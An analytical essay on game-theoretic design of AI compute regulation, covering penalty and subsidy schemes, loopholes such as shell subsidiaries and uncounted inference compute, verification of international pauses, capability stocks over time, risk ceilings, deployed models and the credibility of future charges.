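If the regulator wrongly fines one honest developer in ten and catches only a quarter of violators, no fine can both deter cheating and keep honest developers willing to join. A fine of 120 would deter cheating, but honest developers would stay out. Better detection allows smaller fines to deter cheating without discouraging anyone from joining. Reducing mistaken fines also allows smaller fines to deter cheating, and it makes honest developers more willing to join.

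### Collecting a subsidy without using less compute

Under an equal-rate scheme with t = 6 and L = 4, a registered developer that uses no compute receives 24, even if it has no chips, staff or plans to train anything. An audit can't expose it, because it has reported its compute truthfully.

An existing developer can exploit this by splitting itself up. If it registers five subsidiaries and runs all its compute through one of them, the group pays

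6(x − 5 × 4)

The group still stops at 4 units but now collects 96, whereas a single company would receive nothing. If each unit of public money again costs society an extra 0.3, these payments cost society 28.8, more than the limit's net gain of 20.

In a penalty-only scheme, an empty company collects nothing, but splitting a developer into subsidiaries does increase its compute use. If the penalty rate is at least 6 and the subsidiaries can combine their results, two subsidiaries use their full joint allowance of 8 units, and three are enough for the developer to use 10, as it would without regulation. A regulator can prevent both problems by treating all companies under common control as one developer.

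That rule doesn't stop unrelated people from founding companies just to collect the subsidy. Requiring a record of past compute would keep them out, but it would also exclude genuine newcomers and encourage developers to use more compute before the scheme began. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances are proportional to use, so an idle company would get none, but their rule rewards extra compute. The problem is worse in a voluntary scheme, where the limit must be at least 7 to attract the real developer at a rate of 6, so an empty company would receive at least 6 × 7 = 42.

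Developers with real compute can also make false claims. In a penalty-only scheme that charges for undeclared compute, they gain nothing by concealing the first 4 units. Under equal rates, each concealed unit that the regulator misses is worth 6, so they have an incentive to hide everything. If the regulator sees only a quarter of a developer's compute, the developer uses 8.5 units, more than twice the limit, but appears to use about 2.1 and collects a subsidy of 11.25.

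Raising both rates to 24 restores the effective rate of 6 and brings the developer back to 4 units. But the regulator now sees only 1 of those units and pays the developer a subsidy of 72 for the other 3. Empty companies receive 96 each. The regulator can avoid paying the developer by announcing a limit of 1, the amount of compute it expects to see. The developer then uses 4 units and neither pays a penalty nor receives a subsidy, but empty companies still receive 24 each. This correction works only if the regulator knows what share of compute it is missing.

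### Compute that the limit does not count

Even a developer that conceals nothing can escape a limit that leaves out part of its compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to do this when a law counts the compute used in a training run. A developer can fine-tune an existing model. It can also enlarge a model it has already trained, or use an old model to help train a new one, so that the new run needs less compute. Finally, it can let a finished model use more compute for each answer. This inference compute doesn't count towards the EU's threshold.

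These are normal engineering methods, so a developer may fall below a threshold without trying to. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for all of them. For instance, they suggest that the United States count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They also warn that estimates of how much training compute these methods save come from experiments designed for other purposes.

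The worked example includes all compute in x, but suppose the penalty applies only to training compute, and the developer can replace a unit of training with a unit of inference at an extra cost of 2. Under a limit of 4 with a high penalty rate, the developer uses 4 units for training and adds inference until another unit is worth only 2, for a total of 8 units. Raising the penalty rate further would not reduce this total, because the developer can always avoid the penalty by paying an extra 2 per unit.

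An equal-rate scheme does even worse. At a rate of 6, the developer moves all 8 units to inference, spends 16 on the change (2 per unit) and collects the full subsidy of 24. It ends up with 56, more than the 50 it would have without regulation. The cost of 2 per unit is invented, and inference would be a poor substitute for training in some tasks. But any uncounted substitute limits the effective rate in this way, even if the regulator detects all the compute it is looking for.

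### Growing compute and agreements between countries

Rival countries have no court that can fine them. If one breaks an agreement, the other's main threat is to abandon it too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in which two countries stop research on more capable AI but continue safety research. The agreement restricts how they use their compute, while the amount they own keeps growing.

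One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. If the leader alone stopped its research, the follower would catch up in 12 months rather than six, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own research.

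Gan assumes that each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if it does. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7, and timely discovery takes away 2.2. About a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, since 32% of 2.2 is 0.7. The capped-fine condition applies again because the punishment can't exceed 2.2, so the countries can adjust only the chance of detection. The threat to restart is credible because a country gets 1 from racing but 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances.

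If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of finding it within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

For a 32% chance of discovery, mw must be about 0.383. With 12 months available, m can be as low as 0.032, or about one discovery every 31 months. With less time, monitoring has to be more intensive. Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27m, and neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. This limits m to about 0.056, so the agreement is worthwhile only if the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up.

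The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during the pause. In the calibration, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts after a year of compliance would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need only 5.7. The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

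| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | never |

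Matched safety research makes a disaster during the pause less likely, so both countries gain more from continuing to pause. The last row matters if the rivals are close in compute. At the start of the pause, the follower would then need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement to begin at the assumed cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would allow an agreement to begin.

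These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan assumes the national payoffs and there is no evidence on how much a country values survival or strategic control. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones in the paper's own AI scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait, so its threat to do so isn't credible. The model also leaves out false findings, which weaken deterrence in the compute game. With a 32% chance of discovery, about two thirds of secret programmes would succeed, so the risk deters only governments that weigh the odds as governments in the model do.

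The decline in response time is more robust than any of the dates, because it appears in every variant where the countries have time to respond at the start. In Gan's equations, response time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze each country's compute would stop the decline. Gan takes compute growth as given and doesn't estimate the cost of a freeze or explain how inspectors would verify it.

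## Limits when capability accumulates

A model can bring in money for years after it is trained, and what the developer learns from one training run improves the next. A developer that gives up a unit of training compute this year therefore also gives up income in later years. The one-period game leaves out that later income, so a regulator that based its rates on the game would set them too low.

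### A game over time

Let K be the developer's capability stock, which is what past compute has built up, less what has become obsolete. Compute x is now measured in units per year. It adds to the stock, and obsolescence removes a fraction δ of the stock each year:

yearly change in K = x − δK

Each unit of capability earns v a year, in addition to the net benefit B(x). The example uses v = 0.6 and δ = 0.15, and the developer discounts future income at r = 0.05 a year. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the equation is standard. *Stackelberg Games with the Third Party* (Jiang, Wei and Xue, 2024) uses it for a firm whose knowledge grows with its output and depreciates over time.

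A differential game is a game in continuous time in which the players' choices change a stock that affects their payoffs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes differential games as the natural framework for a contest whose state changes over time, although its own model holds each side's actions constant for simplicity. In the compute game, the regulator announces its scheme for all future years and keeps to it, and the developer then plans its compute.

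A further search found no differential game of AI compute limits with penalties and subsidies, so the worked example's results again come from its own formulas.

The developer's plan depends on the shadow value of capability, which is what one more unit today is worth to it over the future. That unit earns 0.6 a year at first. Obsolescence shrinks the income by 15% a year and discounting shrinks its present value by another 5%, so the shadow value is

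λ = v/(r + δ) = 0.6/0.2 = 3

To find the best plan, add the shadow value of the growth in capability to the developer's current payoff. Mathematicians call the sum the Hamiltonian. Under an equal-rate scheme, it is

ax − (b/2)x² + vK − t(x − L) + λ(x − δK)

At each moment, the developer chooses the x that maximizes this sum. This turns a plan for the whole future into a series of one-period choices, provided that the shadow value λ is correct at every date. To be correct, λ must change by (r + δ)λ − v a year. If the game has no final date, λ stays at 3.

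### Charging for each year's compute

Suppose the regulator applies an equal-rate scheme to each year's compute, with a rate of t and a yearly limit of L. A little more compute now brings the developer a − bx in current benefit and λ in future income, and it costs t. The developer stops where these balance:

x = (a − t + v/(r + δ))/b

In the example, the developer uses 13 − t units of compute. The limit L does not affect this amount, as in the one-period case, because it changes only a lump sum of tL a year. But the shadow value raises the developer's compute by 3 units at every rate t below 10, so the rate needed to bring it down to 4 units rises from 6 to 9.

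| Rate t | Compute per year | Capability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 86.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 46.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 |

The last column is x/δ, the stock at which new capability just replaces what becomes obsolete.

A regulator that looks only at the developer's current accounts could easily charge 6, because those accounts omit the income that today's compute will earn later. The developer would then use 7 units of compute instead of 4. The regulator would avoid this mistake by observing how the developer responds to different rates, because that response already reflects the shadow value.

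A voluntary scheme also becomes more expensive. A developer that stays out now uses 13 units a year, so joining means giving up 9 units, worth 4.5 each on average. To attract it at a rate of 9, the regulator must announce a limit of at least 8.5 and pay a subsidy of 40.5 every year. In the one-period case, a limit of 7 and a subsidy of 18 were enough.

The shadow value also depends on how long the developer expects its capability to be useful. Suppose it plans for ten years and expects its stock to be worth nothing afterwards, perhaps because a different technology will have replaced it. With n years left, the shadow value is

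3(1 − e^(−0.2n))

The rate that holds compute at 4 is 6 plus this amount. It starts at 8.6 and falls to 6.

| Years left | Shadow value | Rate that holds compute at 4 | Compute if the rate stays at 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.4 |

Legislators change tax rates only from time to time. *Subsidizing a New Technology* (2024) reflects this by letting the government change its subsidy only on certain dates, while the firm acts at every moment. If the compute regulator reset its rate once, after five years, the developer would gradually fall from 4 units to 3.3, return to 4 when the rate dropped to 7.9, and then gradually fall to 2.1 by the end.

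A penalty-only scheme avoids the drift. With a yearly limit of 4 and a penalty rate of 9, the developer uses exactly 4 units in each of the ten years. It always gains from using the fourth unit, but a fifth would be worth at most 8.6, which is less than the penalty.

### Charging for accumulated capability

If the danger comes from what a developer's models can do, the regulator may care more about accumulated capability, K, than about this year's compute. It could announce a limit on K and charge z a year for each unit above it. Capability is harder to observe than compute, so the regulator might estimate K from records of past compute, but it would need to know how fast old work becomes obsolete.

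Under equal rates on the stock, one more unit of compute adds one unit of capability, which costs the developer z a year for as long as it lasts. Over the future this amounts to z/(r + δ), or 5z in the example. A yearly charge of 2 on capability is thus equivalent to a charge of 10 on compute, and the developer uses 3 units a year. In general, the charge that holds the stock at K in the long run is

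z = v + (r + δ)(a − bδK)

For K = 20, this is 0.6 + 0.2 × 7 = 2. The announced limit again does not affect the final level of capability. A developer under a stock limit of 10 and another under a limit of 50 would both end up with 20 units, although the second would receive a large subsidy for it.

The developer uses 3 units a year from the start, even if it has no capability yet. Its stock therefore approaches 20 slowly. It takes 4.6 years to get halfway and about 15 to reach 18.

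Dropping the subsidy changes this path considerably. Suppose that capability below 20 is free and the developer pays at least 2 a year for each unit above it. Once it reaches 20, it stays there, using 3 units of compute a year to replace what becomes obsolete. Since nothing penalises it on the way up, one might expect it to use 13 units a year until it hits the limit and then drop to 3. That would be wasteful. A unit of capability built just before the limit earns money only briefly before it takes the place of a unit that the developer could have built later, and the last units of a rushed year are not worth much. With n years to go before it reaches the limit, its best plan is

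x = 13 − 10e^(−0.2n)

The limit therefore reduces the developer's compute use years before it binds. A developer very far from the limit uses close to the unregulated 13 units. With a limit of 20, even a developer that starts from nothing is close enough to the limit to use less, beginning at about 9 units a year and falling to 3 over four and a half years.

| Limit on capability | Compute at the start | Years to reach the limit | Compute from then on | Lowest penalty that holds the limit |
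|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 12.6 | 11.5 | 9 | 0.8 |

Raising the penalty above the amount in the last column has no further effect. With a smaller penalty, the developer exceeds the limit. At a penalty of 1, for example, the developer settles at 53 units of capability whether the limit is 20 or 40, and the limit affects only how fast it builds capability before exceeding it.

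Both stock schemes lead to 20 units, but the penalty-only scheme gets there much sooner. When the developer reaches 20 under the penalty, it would have only about 10 under equal rates. The difference in speed matters if society needs time to prepare. A regulator worried about speed as well as the final level could add a yearly limit on compute.

Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, explain why the second kind of limit is harder to analyse. The follower can take the leader's plan as given if it depends only on the date, but if the plan depends on the state of the game, the follower has to allow for how its own choices will change what the leader does later. A developer under a stock limit has to do this, because the compute it uses today determines when the penalty will begin to matter.

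Pollution rules are a close parallel because greenhouse gases accumulate and nature slowly removes them. *Mean Field Stackelberg Game for Production and Carbon Emission Reduction* (2026) includes a cap on accumulated emissions and a penalty for pollution. Its simulations start with an average stock of 3 and a cap of 3.3, and nature absorbs the stock at a rate of 0.1, which corresponds to δ. The cap adjusts over time. A limit on AI capability might also have to change as society's defences improve.

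### Capability that makes compute more productive

So far, we have assumed that a unit of compute is worth the same to a developer with weak AI models as to one with strong models. But AI models can help with AI research, so compute may be worth more to the developer that already has the best models. We can allow for this by adding gKx to the developer's yearly payoff, with g = 0.03. Each unit of capability K then raises the marginal value of compute x by 0.03.

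Jiang and colleagues' model has a similar term. Knowledge lowers the firm's cost per unit of output until that cost matches the market leader's, so an extra unit of knowledge is worth more to a firm that produces more.

The change raises the rate needed for 4 units in two ways. In the long run, 4 units a year sustain a stock of 26.7, which adds 0.8 to the current value of compute. Capability also becomes more valuable because it makes future compute more productive, and its shadow value rises from 3 to (0.6 + 0.03 × 4)/0.2 = 3.6. The long-run rate is therefore

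6 + 0.8 + 3.6 = 10.4

If the developer starts with no capability, the regulator can hold the developer at 4 units by starting with a rate of 9.6 and raising it towards 10.4 as capability accumulates.

A penalty-only scheme with a fixed rate can fail gradually for the same reason. With a yearly limit of 4 and a penalty of 10, the developer obeys for about four years. By then its stock has reached about 12, and another unit of compute has become worth more than the penalty. The developer then starts to exceed the limit and eventually uses 4.6 units a year. An enforcement agency that looked only at the first years would think the penalty was high enough.

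Errors in the rate also have larger effects in the long run. The formula for long-run compute under equal rates is now

x = (13 − t)/0.65

so a rate that is too low by 1 leads to about 1.5 extra units, because the additional compute builds capability, which makes still more compute worthwhile. If g were 0.06, the same mistake would lead to 3.3 extra units. Weitzman's argument for fixing the amount when the marginal value of compute falls slowly therefore becomes stronger when capability feeds back into its own growth. Short trials would hide the problem. A temporary cut of 1 in the rate raises compute by only about 1 unit at first, since the stock hasn't had time to grow.

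There is a point at which the method stops working altogether. The equations above identify the developer's best plan only if

2g/(δ + r/2) < b

In the example, the left side is 0.34, which is below 1. If g rises to about 0.086, the developer no longer settles at any long-run level. At 0.0875 the left side reaches 1, and beyond that a larger plan always gives the developer a higher payoff, so there is no best plan. The formulas still produce numbers, but they are absurd. With g = 0.1, raising the rate from 14 to 15 doubles compute from 6 units to 12.

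No constant charge per unit could restrain such a developer, because its gains grow with the square of the compute it plans to use, while the charge grows only in proportion to that compute. A quadratic charge could restrain it, because the charge's steepness k adds to b, and so could a ban on exceeding the limit.

In practice, physical constraints would keep compute from becoming infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) includes several of them. In its model, developers reinvest part of their profits in computing equipment, but the equipment's price rises as total orders increase, and compute cannot outgrow the power available to run it. Capability still speeds up its own growth.

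Reinvestment also magnifies the exception for start-ups that cannot borrow. Under equal rates, a more generous limit lets them buy more compute, which produces more profit to reinvest.

### If the regulator misjudges the shadow value

Every rate above depends on how the developer values its future, which the regulator can only estimate. Suppose the regulator believes that the shadow value is 3, but capability actually earns 0.4 or 0.8 a year, so that the true value is 2 or 4. (The example goes back to g = 0.)

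| Scheme | Aim | Result if the value is 2 | Result if it is 3 | Result if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of 9 on yearly compute | 4 units a year | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Penalty of 9 above a yearly limit of 4 | 4 units a year | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Penalty of 12 above a yearly limit of 4 | 4 units a year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal rates of 2 on capability | stock of 20 | 13.3 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Penalty of 2 above a stock of 20 | stock of 20 | 20 | 20 | 26.7 |
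| Penalty of 3 above a stock of 20 | stock of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under equal rates, any mistake about the shadow value changes the result. Under the penalties, an overestimate doesn't change it, and with some margin, neither does an underestimate. As in the one-period case, the drawback of this robustness is that the developer never goes below the limit.

It also matters why the regulator is wrong. Suppose capability does earn 0.6 a year, but the developer is short of money and discounts the future at 15% instead of 5%. The shadow value is again 2, so at a yearly rate of 9 the developer uses 3 units, fewer than the regulator wanted. But under equal rates of 2 on the stock, it uses 5.3 units a year and ends up with 36 units of capability instead of 20. It cares less about both the future income from capability and the future charges, and the charges are larger. A regulator that can't tell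 how patient a developer is has a good reason to charge for compute when the developer uses it. If it has to charge for capability, it needs a larger margin, and holding this developer at 20 units takes a penalty of at least 2.7.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Limits on compute or capability limit danger only indirectly, so a regulator might prefer to cap the danger itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could do this without delaying AI development for too long. In the model, a developer's existing capability helps it build more. The model has no penalties or subsidies and assumes that the developer follows the rule.

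The developer divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability is an index that runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows in proportion to the square root of the compute spent on capability research, and the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the developer spends half of its compute on capability research and takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, covering the second half of the index in the last three months.

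In the model, a powerful AI system adds some risk every month it exists, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both risks for every later system. Capability also accumulates, and the outcome depends on which stock grows faster. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* makes a related point about attacks on the financial system, where the critical quantity is how fast defenders can prevent catastrophes relative to how fast growing capability creates new openings for catastrophe.

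The regulator promises that the monthly rate of catastrophe across three companies will never exceed 0.0492, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The delay is limited because a longer one would let a rival catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, a full-speed transition has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a safety regime lowers this to about 40%. To match these judgments, Gan treats the regime as a one-year pause at the start. This fit requires a month of ordinary safety research to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan measures productivity relative to this value.

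Without safety knowledge, the final model would cause catastrophes at a rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. If the developer put all its compute into safety at the fitted productivity, it would need 17.2 months to reduce the rate to the ceiling, and the deadline allows 30. If productivity is less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever research schedule it sets.

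A workable plan needs somewhat higher productivity, because the developer also has to build the capable model. Gan proposes that the developer do only safety research for the first year, then follow the full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the path takes 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. If all the rest goes to safety, the developer can keep both promises at 0.69 times the fitted productivity. If safety research gets only its usual 5% after the first year, the plan requires 1.08 times the fitted productivity, so it fails at the fitted value. The model doesn't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted productivity.

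Under the more cautious plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. At 0.69 of the fitted productivity, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research would also leave an 8% risk, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value over five years.

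Safety research sometimes does more good later than at the start. If early findings keep their value, a one-year pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the start, where it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research instead triples in productivity as models improve, but half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end, the best time to pause is month 9.2. That leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Neither pause would keep the monthly rate below the ceiling, because the developer afterward goes back to spending only 5% of its compute on safety.

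Gan also compares the ceiling with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, which leave 7.7% for capability research. This resembles Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities. Under fixed shares, each level of capability arrives at a set time, but the risk varies. A ceiling caps the monthly risk, so the delay varies instead. In the table, the risk at full speed is always 75%.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Change in risk under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Change in risk under fixed shares |
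|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | −10.5 points | 12 months | −58.6 points |
| Half | 25 months | +6.6 points | 12 months | −34.7 points |
| A quarter | 52 months | +20.1 points | 12 months | −15.3 points |

A ceiling can raise the total risk because the developer may spend years just below it. But the table makes ceilings in general look worse than they need to be, because it assumes that the developer runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and only then slows down and moves compute into safety. A developer that started with safety research would reach the same ceiling with far less total risk. The direction of the effect also depends on what Gan holds constant. If models become no less dangerous when safety research is half as productive as expected, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. The delay is then almost 33 months, so the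 regulator breaks its second promise in either case.

If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the risk by 5.4 points, because they slow the developer down and it spends longer with each dangerous model. But a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer later moves faster through the most dangerous levels. This benefit depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly risk from new steps. If speed were more dangerous than that, the rapid progress after the pause could raise the risk instead.

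Growing compute also weakens any limit on the share of compute rather than the amount. In a companion paper with the same equations, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that halving the share for capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the transition only from 18 months to 22.1. If the regulator instead freezes the amount of research compute at its starting level, the equations imply a transition of about 32 months, slightly too long for the 12-month deadline.

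The dates and risks in these papers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and other forecasters are less pessimistic. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimate is between 5% and 10%. Assuming a lower risk doesn't change the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan's method lowers the ceiling along with the risk, but they fall to 0.50 and 0.59 if the transition takes 36 months.

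The penalty needed to make a developer follow any of these plans is an open question, but the worked example suggests that a constant penalty would be a poor choice. In Gan's scenario, most of the capability arrives in the last few months, when the developer has its best research tools and its largest stock of compute. If the developer expects to profit from that capability, a unit of research compute is probably worth far more to it in those months than at the start. A penalty that was large enough in the first year might therefore be too small when the danger was greatest.

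## Deployed models and promises about future penalties

A penalty on research compute slows the arrival of new models but leaves existing ones running. If the harm comes from models in use, the regulator must also deal with the stock of deployed models, which shrinks only as fast as people stop using old ones. Charges on a stock are paid over many years, so the developer's response today depends on whether it believes the regulator will still be charging in five or ten years.

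### The stock of models in use

Suppose a developer has 50 models in use and retires 15% of them a year. It then has to release 7.5 new ones a year to keep the number at 50. If the regulator bans all new releases, the number in use after n years is

50e^(−0.15n)

Under the ban, the number of deployed models falls from 50 to 20 in 6.1 years. If the developer retired only 5% a year, this would take 18.3 years, and if it retired none, the number would stay at 50. A partial limit works even more slowly than a ban. If the developer may deploy three new models a year, the number falls toward 20 but takes 12 years to reach 25.

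The delay matters more when the existing models are more dangerous. In Gan's model, a pause in development removes the danger of training stronger models but not the danger from those already in use. At the start of Gan's scenario, that remaining danger is small, because the first model has only about a 1.8% chance of causing a catastrophe during a one-year pause. By the end of the full-speed path, catastrophes occur at a rate of 1.2 a month, half of it from the model already in use. Stopping development at that point would still leave about a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month. In Gan's equations, the danger depends on the most capable model and not on the number of models, so retiring older ones would not reduce it. The worked example instead counts all models alike.

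A yearly charge on each model in use works faster than a ban on new ones. Suppose the 50 models' yearly earnings, after running costs, are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A charge of 6 makes the 30 models that earn less than 6 unprofitable to keep, so the developer withdraws them and keeps the other 20. When the penalty and subsidy rates are equal, the announced limit on the number of models again has no effect. If there is a penalty but no subsidy, a limit of 20 with any charge of at least 6 also leaves 20 models in use.

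A one-off fee at release would not give the developer the same reason to withdraw a model later. With 15% of models retiring each year and a discount rate of 5%, a yearly charge of 6 has the same expected present value as a fee of 30 (6/0.2). A model that earns 8 a year is worth 40 before either charge, so the developer releases it in both cases. If its earnings later fall to 5, the developer withdraws it under the yearly charge but keeps it deployed under the fee, which it has already paid.

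The charge takes the least profitable models out of use, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A model that earns 9 a year stays in use even if it causes 15 in harm, unless the regulator can set a separate charge for it.

Other rules can also keep models running. Faivre and Cen describe a tariff in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for the unused capacity, but a company that is already below 85% saves nothing on that bill by withdrawing another model. If grid capacity made up 2 of each model's yearly running cost, the regulator would need a charge of 8 instead of 6 to remove the same 30 models.

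A charge on released models also misses models that a company uses only internally. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, which Gan analyses, addresses this by restricting AI research to models at least nine months old.

### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take back the copies others have made. If the regulator imposes a yearly charge on models that are already public, the developer pays but can't reduce the number of copies in use, so the charge can only deter future releases.

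Suppose that 10 of the 50 models have public weights and people never stop using them. A ban on new releases then takes 9.2 years to reduce the total to 20, instead of 6.1. If 20 of the 50 are public, the total never falls to 20.

A yearly charge can still be a strong deterrent. A charge of 1 a year costs the developer 5 over the expected life of an ordinary model (1/0.2), but 20 for a public one if the charge never ends (1/0.05). This works only if the developer expects to stay in business and to keep being billed for a model it no longer controls. A one-off fee is better here. Neither a fee nor a yearly charge can encourage the developer to withdraw the model later, but a fee of 20 at release doesn't depend on what the regulator does in ten years' time.

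Keeping the weights secret may not contain a capability for long either. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so that more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls and rules on cloud access can delay this. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences and to control the other things needed to cause harm with the capability, since these may stay scarce for longer.

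*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution about irreversible steps. Society learns about a technology partly by using it and partly by waiting. Restraint today preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous.

### How future charges affect compute today

A charge on accumulated capability raises the question of belief most clearly. Let z(u) be the yearly charge that the developer expects at date u for each unit of capability. A unit of compute used at date t builds one unit of capability, and a share e^(−δ(u−t)) of it is left at date u. That remainder earns v and costs z(u) per unit, and the developer discounts the difference at r. Adding up these amounts over all future dates gives the value of the capability, and the developer uses compute until

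x(t) = (a + ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−(r+δ)(u−t)) (v − z(u)) du)/b

The current charge has no special place in this formula. What counts is the whole series of future charges, with later ones weighing less. If the charge is always 2, the developer uses 3 units a year, as in the previous section. If the regulator announces that a charge of 2 will start later and last forever, the developer already cuts back today:

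| When the charge of 2 starts | Compute now |
|---|---|
| Now | 3 |
| In 5 years | 9.3 |
| In 10 years | 11.6 |
| Never | 13 |

If a developer starts with no capability and believes the five-year announcement, it has 22 units of capability when the charge begins, compared with 46 if it doesn't believe the announcement. The announcement therefore cuts its capability by about half before anyone pays the charge.

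### The temptation to break the promise

In the one-period game, the regulator wanted to withhold subsidies but was willing to collect penalties. However, collecting penalties can also cause problems, because a charge on capability may close services that people rely on, and companies may fight it in court.

A two-year example shows how this affects a promise. At the end of the second year, the developer pays z for each unit of capability it built in either year. For simplicity, the example leaves out obsolescence, discounting and the later income from capability, and the limit is zero. The developer uses 10 − z units of compute in each year, where z is the charge it expects at the time. Using x units in a year does harm of 0.75x², as in the one-period game, and charging z costs society 1.25z².

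| What happens | Charge the developer expects in year 1 | Charge it pays | Compute in year 1 | Compute in year 2 | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator promises 4 and keeps its word | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| It promises 4 but reconsiders in year 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 12.5 |
| It promises 6, planning to reconsider | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 17.5 |
| The developer sees this coming | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6.25 |

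At the start, the best charge is 4, because it restrains the developer in both years. By the second year, the charge can affect only the remaining compute, so the regulator prefers 3. A regulator that plans this cut from the start gains by promising a charge above 4, since it does not have to keep the promise. But a developer that foresees the lower charge uses 7 units in the first year whatever the regulator announces, and the net gain is smaller than if the regulator could commit to its charge. If there were no compute left to restrain in the second year, the regulator would waive the charge completely, and a developer that foresaw this would not hold back and would use 10 units.

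The first row is the open-loop Stackelberg solution, in which the leader announces its choices for the whole game at the start and the follower responds to the entire plan. The last row is the feedback Stackelberg solution, in which the leader moves first in each period and commits only for that period, choosing what is best given the state of the game. *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (2012) draws the same contrast and notes that only the feedback solution is time-consistent, meaning that the leader never wants to revise it. Lü and colleagues credit Simaan and Cruz with noticing in 1973 that a leader's best plan at the start may not remain best later. According to *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022), the inconsistency comes from the leader's own problem, in which the stock depends on the past and the follower's plan depends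 on the future.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) made the problem famous among economists. In one of its examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. Even if it announces that it will never build dams there, people know it will protect the houses once they exist, so they build unless the law forbids it. An AI developer might reason in the same way. If enough hospitals and banks come to depend on its models, imposing a later charge that would shut those models down would do a lot of harm.

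The regulator in these cases need not be short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs all the future consequences of each decision, but it still goes wrong because nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of its current policy affected their earlier decisions.

Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004) describe the same temptation with carbon taxes in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*. A government sets a high tax to get firms to invest in low-carbon technology. After they have invested, it can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes, so cautious firms don't invest. They propose delegating the decision to an agency, an idea from monetary policy. This would work in the two-year example, because an agency that cared only half as much as society about the cost of charging would choose 4 in the second year without having promised anything. However,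 a government that can replace the agency's directors could still undo this.

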